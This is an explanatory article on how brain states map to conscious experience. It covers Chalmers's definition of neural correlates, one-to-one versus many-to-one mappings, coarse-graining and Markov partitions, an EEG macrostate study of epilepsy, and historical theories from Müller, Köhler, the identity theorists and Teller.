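# How brain states map to conscious experience: neural correlates, coarse-graining and the limits of prediction

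## What a neural correlate of consciousness is, and what kinds of mapping are possible

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is, roughly, the part of the brain's activity that corresponds directly to an experience, such as seeing red or tasting pineapple. The search for such correlates has been the main empirical programme in the neuroscience of consciousness since about 1990. It rests on the assumption that a person's experience depends in some regular way on the state of their brain, but researchers still disagree about what kind of regularity this is. A brain may never be in exactly the same overall state twice, yet the same pain or the same shade of red seems to recur. Anyone matching experiences with brain states therefore has to decide which differences between brain states matter.

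"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like for a person to see a colour or have a headache. A phenomenal state is a state of experience, defined by what it is like to be in it. Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a mental representation has when the person can use it freely in reasoning, speech and the control of action. Experimenters depend on access for their evidence. Nobody can observe another person's experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) points out, so researchers rely on reports and other behaviour. In practice, they correlate a brain measurement with a report or a button press, and assume that the report is right about the experience.

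### What researchers try to correlate

In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2000) distinguishes several things that a researcher might want to match with the brain. One is whether a creature is conscious at all. Another is its background state, such as being awake, asleep, dreaming or under hypnosis. Chalmers cites a proposal by the sleep researcher Allan Hobson, who arranged levels of brain chemicals in a three-dimensional space, with wakefulness in one region and REM sleep, the stage richest in dreams, in another. Most of the work, though, concerns the contents of consciousness, meaning the particular image, sound or thought that a person is experiencing. Contents and background states may have correlates in different parts of the brain. On the evidence of the time, Chalmers thought it plausible that background states involve the thalamus, a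 relay structure deep in the brain, while specific contents depend on processes in the cortex.

A correlate of a single experience would be of little use, because vision scientists want to know what differs in the brain between, for example, seeing a horizontal line and seeing a vertical one. They need a set of alternative experiences. Chalmers defines a phenomenal family as a set of mutually exclusive experiences that together cover a domain. All the colours a person can experience at one point in the visual field form a family, because anyone who has a colour experience at that point has exactly one of them. An ambiguous experience counts as a separate member. Total visual experiences form a far larger family, and being conscious and not being conscious form a family of two. The members can be as coarse or as fine as one likes, as long as the person's current conscious state determines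 which one is present.

### Chalmers's definition

*Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a 1902 article in *Science* that urged researchers to study consciousness as a biological problem. The modern search took shape when Francis Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, asked where in the brain the neural correlates of consciousness are. They assumed that only some of the neuronal processes active at any moment correlate with consciousness, and they wanted to know how these differ from the rest. They declined to define consciousness, to avoid doing so prematurely, but hypothesised that neurons firing in near-synchrony, at roughly 40 to 70 cycles a second, bind the features of an object together. In a later book, Crick suggested that a person sees red "if and only if" certain neurons behave in a certain way. Fink (2016), in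 *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, credits that book with spreading the term "neural correlate of consciousness".

Chalmers thought this too strong. He defined an NCC as the smallest neural system N whose states map to conscious states in such a way that, as long as certain conditions C hold, each state of N is sufficient for the conscious state it maps to. Most of the field has since adopted some form of this definition.

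The mapping pairs neural states with conscious states. A correlate of a whole family of conscious states needs a different neural state for each member, such as one for seeing a horizontal line and another for seeing a vertical one. Any pairing will do for background states, but for contents Chalmers also requires that what the neural state represents match what the person experiences. A systematic match lets researchers predict experiences that were not in their data, whereas an arbitrary list of pairings covers only the cases they have already studied. Kozuch and Kok (2026) build their method on this condition in *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, reasoning that a neural system that represents green cannot be the basis of an experience of red.

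To say that a neural state suffices for an experience is a stronger claim than to say that it correlates with one. As Mckilliam (2024) observes in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, a watch may read five o'clock whenever the pub opens, but turning the watch forward does not open the pub. A state of N must bring the experience with it as a matter of natural law, though other states may do so too. If a state of one system and a state of another are each enough for pain but do not always occur together, Chalmers says, both would seem to be correlates of pain, although neither is necessary for it. Fink adds that people do not notice the death of single neurons and that patients sometimes regain a lost capacity after brain damage, so it would be rash to decide in advance that only one population of neurons can suffice for an experience. Requiring necessity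 would also rule out, by definition, a silicon implant ever taking over from damaged tissue.

Fink, however, objects to dropping necessity. An anaesthetist who looks for one sufficient state for pain and doesn't find it cannot conclude that the patient feels nothing, because another sufficient state may be present. Fink would therefore require types of neural event to be necessary as well as sufficient, but individual events only to be sufficient. This proposal depends on a one-to-one mapping between types, which Fink admits may not exist.

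Sufficiency alone is too weak a condition, because the state of the whole brain suffices for every experience its owner is having, and we learn nothing about any one of them by citing it. Fink's opera-goer, for example, hears a chord while also looking at a red dress and suffering from an uncomfortable chair. The definition therefore includes the word "smallest", which means that no proper part of N may have states that suffice on their own. This condition is harder to apply when an area represents the same content many times over, so that several small parts of it each suffice. If the states of those parts always occur together, Chalmers would count their union as the correlate.

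The conditions C specify the range of cases over which the correlation must hold, and the choice of range determines which systems qualify. In healthy brains in everyday surroundings, nearly every stage of the visual system correlates with what the person sees, even the retina to some extent. Experimenters separate the stages with unusual inputs, as in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different image and experience alternates between the two while the input stays the same. Electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain can separate stages that no image can. Lesions can mislead, because damage just downstream of N might abolish an experience while leaving N's activity unchanged. This would not show that N was never the correlate in the intact brain; by that reasoning, the right lesion could disqualify almost any candidate. Chalmers's conditions therefore cover a normally functioning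 brain, with unusual inputs and limited stimulation, and exclude lesions, which he treats as indirect evidence.

Chalmers distinguishes the total NCC from the core NCC. The total NCC is everything physically required for an experience, and it is sufficient on its own. The core NCC is the specific process that tracks the experience, and it is sufficient only while the rest of the brain functions normally. So even if the core NCC of a visual experience is in temporal cortex, we wouldn't expect that tissue to produce the experience when isolated from the rest of the brain.

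A good candidate for a core NCC is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe. Its activity rises when people experience faces, damage to it can impair the experience of faces while sparing much else, and stimulating it alters that experience. Mckilliam accepts these findings but objects to the word "sufficient". The brain can represent a face without the person consciously seeing one, so something further must make the representation conscious. Treating that further factor as a background condition hides what Mckilliam regards as the central question in the field. This objection is fair against any attempt to explain why a state is conscious at all, but weaker against the narrower task of finding out which brain states go with which contents in someone who is already conscious of them.

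A smaller difficulty is that Chalmers's definition identifies the correlate with the system N, which persists whatever state it is in. Read literally, the definition gives a person who never tastes jackfruit a neural correlate of tasting it, just as, in Fink's comparison, a washing machine has a lingerie setting even if its owner never uses it. *Mathematics and the Brain* (2019) notes that the phrase "neuronal mechanisms" is similarly vague, since it can mean a piece of anatomy or a pattern of activity. Fink proposes treating the state or process as the correlate instead. This is the natural choice for questions about mappings, because a mapping connects states with experiences.

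### One-to-one, many-to-one and one-to-many

Suppose, for simplicity, that the family of colours at one point in the visual field contains only red, green and blue, and that a neural system has six states. Here are three ways the states might correspond to the colours.

| Brain state | One-to-one | Many-to-one | One-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | red |
| 2 | green | red | red or green |
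| 3 | blue | green | green |
| 4 | none | green | green |
| 5 | none | blue | blue |
| 6 | none | blue | blue |

In the one-to-one column, each colour goes with exactly one brain state, so an observer can infer either from the other. States 4 to 6 go with no colour experience, because there are only three colours and no two states can share one. In the many-to-one column, an observer can still infer the experience from the brain state, but someone who knows only that the person sees red cannot tell whether the system is in state 1 or state 2. In the one-to-many column, state 2 goes sometimes with red and sometimes with green, so an observer cannot always infer the experience from the brain state.

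In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. One-to-one and many-to-one mappings from brain states to experiences are both functions. A one-to-many relation is not, because state 2 has two outputs. It also cannot satisfy Chalmers's definition, because if the person can see either red or green while the system is in state 2 under conditions C, then state 2 is not sufficient for either experience. At most, it is sufficient for seeing one or the other. A researcher who finds such a relation might conclude that the system is not an NCC for colour, that the conditions were too loose, or that "state 2" lumps together two states that a better instrument would separate.

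In *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes (2015) reaches a similar conclusion starting from measurement. If a brain area takes on only five states while a person has ten different experiences, its states cannot account for all ten. Haynes therefore requires that every experience under study be assigned a brain state, and that no brain state be assigned to two experiences. These requirements apply only to a system proposed as the carrier of those experiences. For example, motor cortex can be in the same state whether a person is looking at a dog or a cat, and this violates the requirements only if someone proposes that motor cortex explains the difference between the two experiences.

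Haynes maps experiences to brain states, and in that direction the requirements are called "total" and "injective". Haynes also allows an experience to have several brain states, provided none of them ever occurs with a different experience. Strictly speaking, this conflicts with treating the mapping as a function, because a function cannot have two outputs for one experience. Mapping brain states to experiences instead removes the conflict. The ban on shared brain states then means that the mapping is a function, and the demand that every experience have a brain state means that the function reaches every experience in the family. The one-to-one and many-to-one columns of the table meet both requirements, but the one-to-many column fails at state 2.

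Philosophers call a closely related idea supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule. The copy sells for less than the original, but the arrangement of colours on its canvas has to be the same. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970. Applied to consciousness, it means that experience cannot differ without some physical difference. Almost everyone accepts some version of this claim under the actual laws of nature, but philosophers disagree about whether a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience if the laws were different. Chalmers thinks it could, but his definition of an NCC relies only on the actual laws.

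Supervenience allows physical differences that make no difference to experience, so it is compatible with both one-to-one and many-to-one mappings. It excludes only one-to-many relations, and only when the physical description is complete. If a patch of visual cortex is in the same state on two occasions and the person sees red on one and green on the other, supervenience may still hold, because something outside the patch may have differed.

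### Why the type of mapping depends on grain

Whether one brain state or many go with an experience depends on the grain, the level of detail at which someone tells brain states apart. In the many-to-one column, if a scanner cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6, or a researcher chooses to ignore those differences, three states are left, each with its own colour. The mapping has become one-to-one, although nothing has changed in the brain or in the experience. Grouping detailed states into classes and treating each class as a single state is called coarse-graining, and it can also make a mapping misleading. If a researcher puts states 2 and 3 into the same class, that class goes sometimes with red and sometimes with green, a one-to-many relation that only the grouping has produced.

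Experiences, like brain states, can be described more or less finely. If the person looks more carefully and reports scarlet in state 1 and crimson in state 2, what was counted as one experience with two brain states becomes two experiences with one brain state each. Fink's examples get broader, from the colour oxblood to red, then to colour experience and visual experience in general, and each type can include more brain states than the one before. Kozuch and Kok specify a visual experience by listing the hue and brightness in each region of the visual field, and how large a region should be depends on the researcher's purposes. Two experiences that get the same description with regions of one square degree may get different descriptions with regions a tenth of that size.

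Hobson's correlate of wakefulness is a whole region in a space of chemical levels. It is one state if we count regions, but a vast number if we count the points inside. The claims that wakefulness has one neural correlate and that it has millions could therefore both be true of the same brain, so anyone making either claim has to specify how finely they are dividing both the chemistry and wakefulness.

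## How coarse-graining turns many brain states into a few

To coarse-grain a system, a researcher divides its detailed states into labeled groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. This division is called a partition. For example, if each of 100 neurons is either firing or silent, together they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A researcher who records only how many neurons are firing needs just 101 labels, from 0 to 100. The label 0 applies to a single state, whereas the label 50 applies to about 10²⁹ states, which the researcher then treats as the same.

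The voltages and firing rates of real neurons vary continuously, so a state of n neurons is a point in an n-dimensional space, and a cell of a partition is a region of that space. Hobson's region for wakefulness is one such cell. Any rule that gives each point exactly one label produces a partition, whether the rule comes from the recording equipment or from the experiences the researcher wants to explain.

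### Groupings made by instruments and by experience

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen and gives one number for each small cube of the brain, called a voxel. *The Brain from Within* points out that even the smallest voxel of grey matter contains millions of neurons. The signal does not show how many of them are firing, so any two firing patterns with the same effect on the signal get the same number.

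Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, also merges brain states. *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* sets out the usual model, V = LJ + ε, where V is the recorded voltages, J is the currents in the cortex, L is how they spread through the head to the electrodes, and ε is noise. The model usually has far more possible sources than electrodes, so some nonzero patterns of current D satisfy LD = 0. Adding such a pattern to J changes the brain's activity but not the recording. According to *Bioelectromagnetism in Human Brain Research*, infinitely many arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages, so researchers have to add assumptions to locate the sources.

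Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2005), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, group neural states by experience instead. They start from one of Chalmers's phenomenal families and put all the neural states that go with the same member into one cell. In the many-to-one example with six brain states and three colours, this gives the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, labelled red, green and blue. States 1 and 2 may be physically very different, and they share a cell only because the person sees red in both. Any states in which the person sees no colour need a cell of their own.

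The members of a phenomenal family exclude one another, so the cells, or sets of brain states, that correspond to them do not overlap if each brain state maps to only one experience. This holds whether the mapping is one-to-one or many-to-one. If the relation were one-to-many, some brain states would belong to two cells, and the cells would not form a partition.

An instrument may group brain states in ways that don't match the differences in what a person experiences. If a scanner gives different readings for two states in which the person sees the same red, a researcher can merge them later. But if it gives the same reading when the person sees red as when they see green, no later analysis can separate the two states.

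### From brain dynamics to a sequence of labels

Brain states change, and each change may carry the brain into another cell. Let Φ be the rule that takes a state to the state one time step later. Starting from a state x, the brain passes through Φ(x), Φ(Φ(x)) and so on, and an observer who writes down the label at each step gets a sequence such as red, red, green, blue. Symbolic dynamics is the study of a system through such sequences. Atmanspacher and beim Graben connect the brain's states with their label sequences by the relation

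π∘Φ = σ∘π.

The symbol ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. The map π takes a detailed state to its whole sequence of labels, past and future, with a marker at the present. The operation σ shifts the sequence one place to the left, so the next label becomes the present one. On the left-hand side, the brain moves forward one step and the observer writes out the sequence for the new state. On the right-hand side, the observer writes out the sequence for the old state and then shifts it, which gives the same result.

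This is true of every partition, however badly chosen, so it is not a discovery about the brain. It follows from the definition of π, as *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* (beim Graben and Atmanspacher, 2006) explains. A stronger condition, that the labels follow a rule of their own, can fail. Let L be the map from a detailed state to its present label only. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition as the existence of a rule ψ, acting on labels alone, for which L∘Φ = ψ∘L. If there is such a rule, an observer can forget the detailed states and still work out every later label. This requires that any two states that share a label now also share a label at the next step, as *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) explains.

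When the brain's changes are partly random, the same idea applies to probabilities. Suppose a system has four detailed states. The table gives the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in one step, and the total probability of landing in each of two cells.

| Present state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To {1, 2} | To {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
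| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

We can group the states into A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. States 1 and 2 have different transition probabilities to individual states, but each has a 0.8 probability of staying in A. States 3 and 4 each have a 0.4 probability of moving to A. An observer who knows only the current group can therefore predict the next group as well as one who knows the exact state. This also holds over more steps. For example, the probability of being in A two steps after starting there is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the full table gives the same result from either state 1 or state 2.

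The states can also be grouped into C = {1, 3} and D = {2, 4}. The probability of staying in C is 0.6 from state 1 but 0.7 from state 3, so the label C alone does not determine it. Earlier labels now help predict the next one. In the long run, the probability of staying in C is about 0.634 if the previous label was also C and about 0.646 if it was D, because a system that has just arrived from D is more likely to be in state 3 than one that was already in C.

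A process is Markov if knowing its past doesn't improve predictions made from its present state. The four detailed states form a Markov process by construction. The labels A and B do too, but C and D do not. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the labels are Markov for every starting distribution if and only if all the states in a cell have the same total probability of moving to each of the other cells, a theorem restated in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026). In practice, a grouping that nearly meets this condition may be good enough. A difference between 0.634 and 0.646 would be hard to detect in most data, and Atay and colleagues propose measures of how far a grouping is from meeting the condition.

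Atmanspacher and beim Graben require the cells that experience picks out to be stable under the brain's dynamics. Their original paper describes two forms of stability. With a suitable time step, wakefulness and sleep alternate in a fixed cycle. Finer experiences have no fixed order, but a person can get from any one of them to any other in enough steps, and their labels should form a Markov process. In *Contextual emergence of mental states*, Atmanspacher (2015) argues that if the cells are unstable, the boundaries between them blur over time and the idea of a mental state becomes ill-defined. Atmanspacher and beim Graben would consider the instability of any cognitive states a strong argument against using those states in a theory.

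That goes beyond Chalmers's definition, which requires only that a neural state be sufficient for the experience at the time. Suppose that in the example a person sees red in states 1 and 3 and green in states 2 and 4. Grouping the states by colour then gives C and D, whose labels are not Markov. This would be a reason to look for better categories for predicting the person's experiences, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to doubt that the person sees red. Stability is better understood as a test of whether experiences form a self-contained level of description than as a test of whether someone is having them.

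### Contextual emergence

The table does not show which states go with red. Requiring Markov labels does not settle the grouping either, since putting all four states into one cell meets that requirement, and so does giving each state its own cell. Something else has to determine the grouping. Atmanspacher and beim Graben explain this with contextual emergence, a relation in which a lower-level description supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for a higher-level one.

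Bishop and Atmanspacher (2006), in *Contextual Emergence in the Description of Properties*, use temperature to illustrate the relation. To introduce temperature, a physicist needs the mechanics of the particles but also has to specify thermal equilibrium, the stable condition in which a temperature is well defined. On their view, this condition comes from thermodynamics and is not part of the mechanical description. Atmanspacher suggests that, for the brain, an experiment can supply the context. A study that compares two tasks requires dividing neural states into two classes, and the researcher has to find a stable way to do so. The researcher therefore first groups individual neural states into classes and then relates those classes to mental states.

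Contextual emergence and supervenience can both be true of the same brain, although they seem to be opposites. In supervenience, the neural state is sufficient but not necessary for the experience. This is a claim about states, that fixing the complete physical state also fixes the experience, whereas contextual emergence is mainly a claim about descriptions. Someone with a complete record of a brain's activity, but no reports or other evidence about experience, would not know which differences between neural states mattered to the person. Atmanspacher and beim Graben regard the two claims as complementary and say that contextual emergence does not decide between one-to-one and many-to-one mappings.

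They are less careful when they say that being in a conscious state implies that the corresponding neural system is active. This makes the system necessary for the experience itself. Chalmers left that condition out of his definition, and defenders of multiple realisation would reject it. The weaker claim about descriptions is enough for their scheme. Atmanspacher later stressed that contextual emergence relates levels of description, not levels of nature, so it does not support the idea that experience is something more than brain activity.

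### Recovering a detailed state from its history

A partition discards detail at every moment, but the sequence of labels over time may recover it. The doubling map is a simple example. It takes a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. Suppose numbers below one half are labelled 0 and the rest are labelled 1. At any moment, each label covers infinitely many numbers.

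Starting from 0.3, the map produces 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again, and the labels run 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. An observer learns from the first label that the starting number was below 1/2, and from the second that its double was at least 1/2, so the starting number was at least 1/4. The third label narrows the range to between 1/4 and 3/8. Each new label halves the interval. Ten labels leave a width of less than a thousandth, and the whole infinite sequence leaves a single number. Adler shows in *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* that the labels are the binary digits of the starting number.

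Fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/2 and 3/8, have two binary expansions. For example, 0.1000… and 0.0111… both equal 1/2, just as 0.5 and 0.4999… are equal in decimals. If the boundary between the cells belongs to neither cell, as in Adler's version, each of these fractions has two label sequences. Although there are infinitely many such fractions, *On the hyperbolic automorphisms of the 2-torus and their Markov partitions* (2008) notes that they form only a countable set and that the vast majority of numbers have one sequence. Assigning 1/2 to the upper cell, as above, removes the ambiguity.

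A partition is generating if each complete sequence of labels picks out at most one detailed state. If the system can also run backwards, the sequence includes past labels too. Many partitions fail this test. Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole-number part, and label each result "middle" if it lies between 1/4 and 3/4 and "outer" otherwise. The numbers 0.3 and 0.7 are both middle. They become 0.6 and 0.4, also both middle, and then 0.2 and 0.8, both outer. The two numbers always stay equally far from one half, on opposite sides, so their labels always match and an observer who sees only the labels can't tell them apart.

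If experience divided neural states by a generating partition, many neural states would go with seeing red now, but only one of them would fit the person's entire stream of experience. The number of brain states that go with an experience would therefore depend on how long the experience lasts. The one-to-one match over a complete history is an ideal limit. It requires a system free of chance and an endless sequence with no mistakes, whereas people live for a finite time and report their experiences imperfectly.

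A generating partition differs from a grouping like A and B in the four-state example. States 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for every future sequence of labels, so the future labels never reveal which of the two the system started in. In the doubling map, the future labels reveal the exact starting number, but the present label does not determine the next one. Both 0.1 and 0.3 have the label 0, yet 0.1 moves to 0.2, with label 0, and 0.3 moves to 0.6, with label 1. If the starting number is random, with all numbers equally likely, the labels behave like tosses of a fair coin. They are Markov, because earlier labels do not help to predict the next. Atay and colleagues call a level "informationally closed" only if the detailed state adds nothing to a prediction of the next label. A and B meet this standard, but the labels of the doubling map do not, because anyone who knew the exact number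 could predict every later label.

Atmanspacher and beim Graben favour Markov partitions, which combine Markov labels with the ability to recover the detailed state, but they admit that generating partitions are "explicitly known for only very few examples". Their 2006 paper names the torus map, the standard map and the Hénon map. These are all two-dimensional mathematical systems, while a brain has billions of neurons. Little had changed by the time of *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026), which says that generating partitions have been proved to exist only for hyperbolic systems, where nearby states move apart exponentially fast in some directions and together in others. It lists whether they exist and how to construct them as open problems for systems that have many dimensions or are of unknown type.

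Experimenters often turn a chaotic signal into symbols by noting when it crosses a convenient threshold. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes the mathematician's work on the tent map, a simple chaotic system, which found that arbitrary partitions can severely misrepresent such a system and make its entropy, a measure of how varied its behaviour is, look too low. *Complementary Observables and Non-Boolean Logic Outside Quantum Physics* (2015) calls the instability of non-generating cells "a disaster" for a robust coarse-grained description. Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest that psychology is so fragmented because its theories rest on ad hoc partitions with no well-defined mapping between them, but this remains a conjecture because nobody has found a generating partition for a brain.

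*Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)* (Moyal, Fekete and Edelman, 2019) uses coarse-graining in a theory of what experience is. It proposes that the contents of consciousness have the same structure as a set of coarse states, and that these states are the cells of a generating or Markov partition. To test this directly, a researcher would first have to find such a partition in brain data.

### Looking for macrostates in an EEG recording

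In *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008) tried to find coarse states, or macrostates, from brain data alone. They knew of no general algorithm for finding a grouping whose labels are Markov, so they looked for metastable states, which a system stays in for a long time before switching to another. Because switches are rare, earlier states add almost nothing to a prediction once the current state is known, so the labels are approximately Markov.

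Their data came from one patient with petit-mal epilepsy, which causes frequent seizures lasting a few seconds, during which the person does not respond. They chose this condition because they expected two clearly different states, mentally present and mentally absent, with many switches between them. The recording used 19 electrodes and lasted 89 minutes, of which 71 remained after they removed artefacts. Those 71 minutes contained 1,064,435 data points, each a set of 19 voltages.

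Allefeld and colleagues cut this 19-dimensional space in half at the median, along the direction in which the data varied most, and then repeated the procedure on each half. After fifteen rounds they had 32,768 cells, each containing 32 or 33 data points. They called these cells "microstates", though each was already a coarse state of the brain, because the electrodes had merged the activity of enormous numbers of neurons. They then counted how often the recording passed from one cell to another and used the counts to build a matrix of transition probabilities.

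Such a matrix has eigenvalues, numbers that show how quickly different patterns in the system fade. The method converts each eigenvalue λ into a timescale, T = −1/log|λ|, and ranks the timescales from longest to shortest. If the cells fall into two groups with rare switches between them, the first two timescales will be much longer than the third. The position of the largest ratio between one timescale and the next therefore indicates how many macrostates to look for, and another algorithm assigns the cells to them. In a test on a simulated system with four metastable states, the largest ratio, 5.02, was between the fourth and fifth timescales, and the method recovered the four states.

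For the patient's raw voltages, the largest ratio was 2.15, which indicated three macrostates. One contained about 99 per cent of the data and matched the normal EEG. During seizures, however, the system switched rapidly among all three, including the normal one, because the labels changed with the individual waves of the seizure. Allefeld and colleagues called this only partially successful. They then replaced the voltages with a measure of the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation, which changes more slowly than the waves. The largest ratio, now 4.23, clearly indicated two macrostates. One contained 98 per cent of the data and corresponded to normal EEG, and the other corresponded to seizures, "except for short relapses". When they kept only the direction of the oscillation, the largest ratio fell to 1.21 and no clear grouping remained.

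The result shows that a method with no information about the patient's mental state can find a division that matches that state. The success is modest because seizures of this kind are easy to see in an EEG, and the method seems to have relied mainly on the strength of the oscillations. The researchers also chose the second measure after the first had failed to give the two states they expected. They checked the macrostates against the seizures visible in the recording, not against a separate test of whether the patient was aware. Atmanspacher's 2015 summary uses the terms "perfect agreement" and "subjects", but the original paper reports one patient and some relapses. The presence or absence of consciousness is also about the coarsest distinction among conscious states, and the study does not show whether the method could separate one colour experience from another.

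## The view that each experience has exactly one brain state

People believed the mapping was one-to-one long before anyone could record from a human brain. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, wrote in an early dissertation that anyone who properly understood either the soul or the body could construct the other from it. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, traces the idea from Fechner to the physicist Ernst Mach, who proposed in 1865 that every psychological event has a corresponding physical event, and that identical psychological events correspond to identical physical ones. Mach's rule excludes a many-to-one mapping, in which an experience of the same shade of red could occur with two different brain states.

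### Müller's axioms and Köhler's isomorphism

The psychologist Georg Elias Müller wanted something more exact than Fechner's talk of parallel processes, and in *Zur Psychophysik der Gesichtsempfindungen* (1896) he set out five "psychophysical axioms". The first three concern how conscious states correspond to material processes. First, every conscious state depends on a material process, which Müller called the psychophysical process. Second, equal, similar or different sensations correspond to equal, similar or different processes, and vice versa. Third, the process can vary in as many independent directions as the sensation. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so a process that could vary in only one way could not underlie colour experience.

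The words "and conversely" make the second axiom a one-to-one claim. Equal processes go with equal sensations, and vice versa. Later writers have often kept only one direction of this claim. In *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, Lehar (2003) takes Müller to mean that an experience cannot contain more information than the brain state that encodes it. On this reading, different experiences must have different brain states, but a brain state may contain any amount of extra detail that the person never experiences. Lehar regards mind and brain as two aspects of the same thing, yet this principle is compatible with a many-to-one mapping from brain states to experiences.

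Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, built on Müller's axioms in 1929. The Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Köhler wanted to use experience as evidence about brain processes that nobody could yet observe. For instance, sounds can be arranged along a line by loudness, so the underlying processes should have the same kind of order, whatever they are made of. Köhler went further than Müller and applied the principle to order within a single experience. If a person sees one white dot between two others, something in the brain process must correspond to "between". Köhler called this principle isomorphism, from the Greek for "equal form".

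In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that also preserves the relations among the things it maps. The Gestalt doctrine was looser, and *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory* (Luchins and Luchins, 1999) explains that it required similar structures but no one-to-one correspondence between elements. Köhler wrote that molecular events in the brain do not much resemble experience, and looked for the resemblance in large-scale processes. Two brain states with different molecular details could therefore share the structure that resembles experience. Köhler held an early form of the one-to-one view only if we treat brain states with the same large-scale structure as the same state.

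According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), Köhler also thought that the processes underlying experience were electrical currents flowing across well-defined regions of the brain, not confined to individual neurons. In the 1950s, Karl Lashley laid gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex and Roger Sperry inserted mica plates into the cortex of cats to disrupt any such currents. The animals could still tell visual patterns apart. Köhler disputed these tests, but most researchers abandoned the idea that currents underlie experience. The tests did not settle whether some other brain process has the structure of experience.

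Late in life Köhler argued that a mismatch in structure between perception and brain processes would prove dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, and that a match would support monism, the view that they are one. Vernazzani rejects isomorphism, or a match in structure, as a guide to metaphysics. Two things can match in structure without being identical, as the days of the week and the seven notes of a scale do when they are put in the same order.

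### The identity theory

The philosophers U. T. Place (1956), Herbert Feigl (1958) and J. J. C. Smart (1959) made the stronger claim that experiences *are* brain processes. They did not mean that "pain" and the name of some brain process have the same meaning. Place compared the claim to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. People could talk about lightning for centuries before scientists discovered this, and in the same way, someone can describe a pain while knowing nothing about neurons.

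Place also responded to an obvious objection. A person who stares at a red patch and then looks at a white wall sees a green after-image, but a surgeon would find nothing green in that person's brain. Place answered that there is no green object to find. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at something green. A brain process can be an experience of that sort without being green.

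The theory has a weaker and a stronger version, based on the distinction between tokens and types. In the word "banana", the letter *a* is one type with three tokens. Token identity, the weaker version, is the claim that each particular pain, such as the one someone felt at noon, is a particular brain event. It allows that pain and another an hour later to be different kinds of brain event. Type identity, the stronger version, is the claim that pain, as a kind of experience, is a kind of brain process. Only this version requires a one-to-one mapping between kinds of experience and kinds of brain process.

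In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), which reprints his 1958 essay with a postscript, Feigl allows that the correlations from experience to brain may be one-one or one-many. "One-many" here means that one experience goes with several brain states, so the mapping from brain to experience is many-to-one.

A one-many correlation is a problem for type identity because identity is transitive. If pain is process A and also process B, then A is B. Someone who finds that A and B are different processes must either give up one of the identities or say that pain is a broader type that includes both. Temperature in physics is a precedent for such a type. The temperature of a simple gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and an enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same average.

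### Teller's linking propositions

Vision scientists often infer something about neurons from what people see, or the reverse, without stating the assumption that connects them. In 1984 the vision scientist Davida Teller set out these assumptions as "linking propositions". The testable ones have the form *people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in one of the states Z*.

Teller separated the claim "same brain state, same percept" from its converse, "same percept, same brain state". In the example with six brain states and three colours, the many-to-one mapping sends states 1 and 2 to red. It satisfies "same brain state, same percept", because state 1 always goes with red and so does state 2. It violates "same percept, same brain state", because the person sees the same red in two different states. If M\* is the mapping from brain states to percepts, and b₁ and b₂ are any two brain states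 that go with percepts, the claims are:

- If b₁ = b₂, then M\*(b₁) = M\*(b₂).
- If M\*(b₁) = M\*(b₂), then b₁ = b₂.

Every function, including a many-to-one function, satisfies the upper line, but only a one-to-one function also satisfies the lower line. Each claim has an equivalent form that is easy to mistake for the other claim. For example, "same brain state, same percept" is equivalent to "different percepts, different brain states". So a researcher who shows that the brain state differs whenever the experience differs has confirmed only the upper line, which nearly everyone already accepts. To rule out a many-to-one mapping, the researcher would have to show that the brain state is the same whenever the experience is the same.

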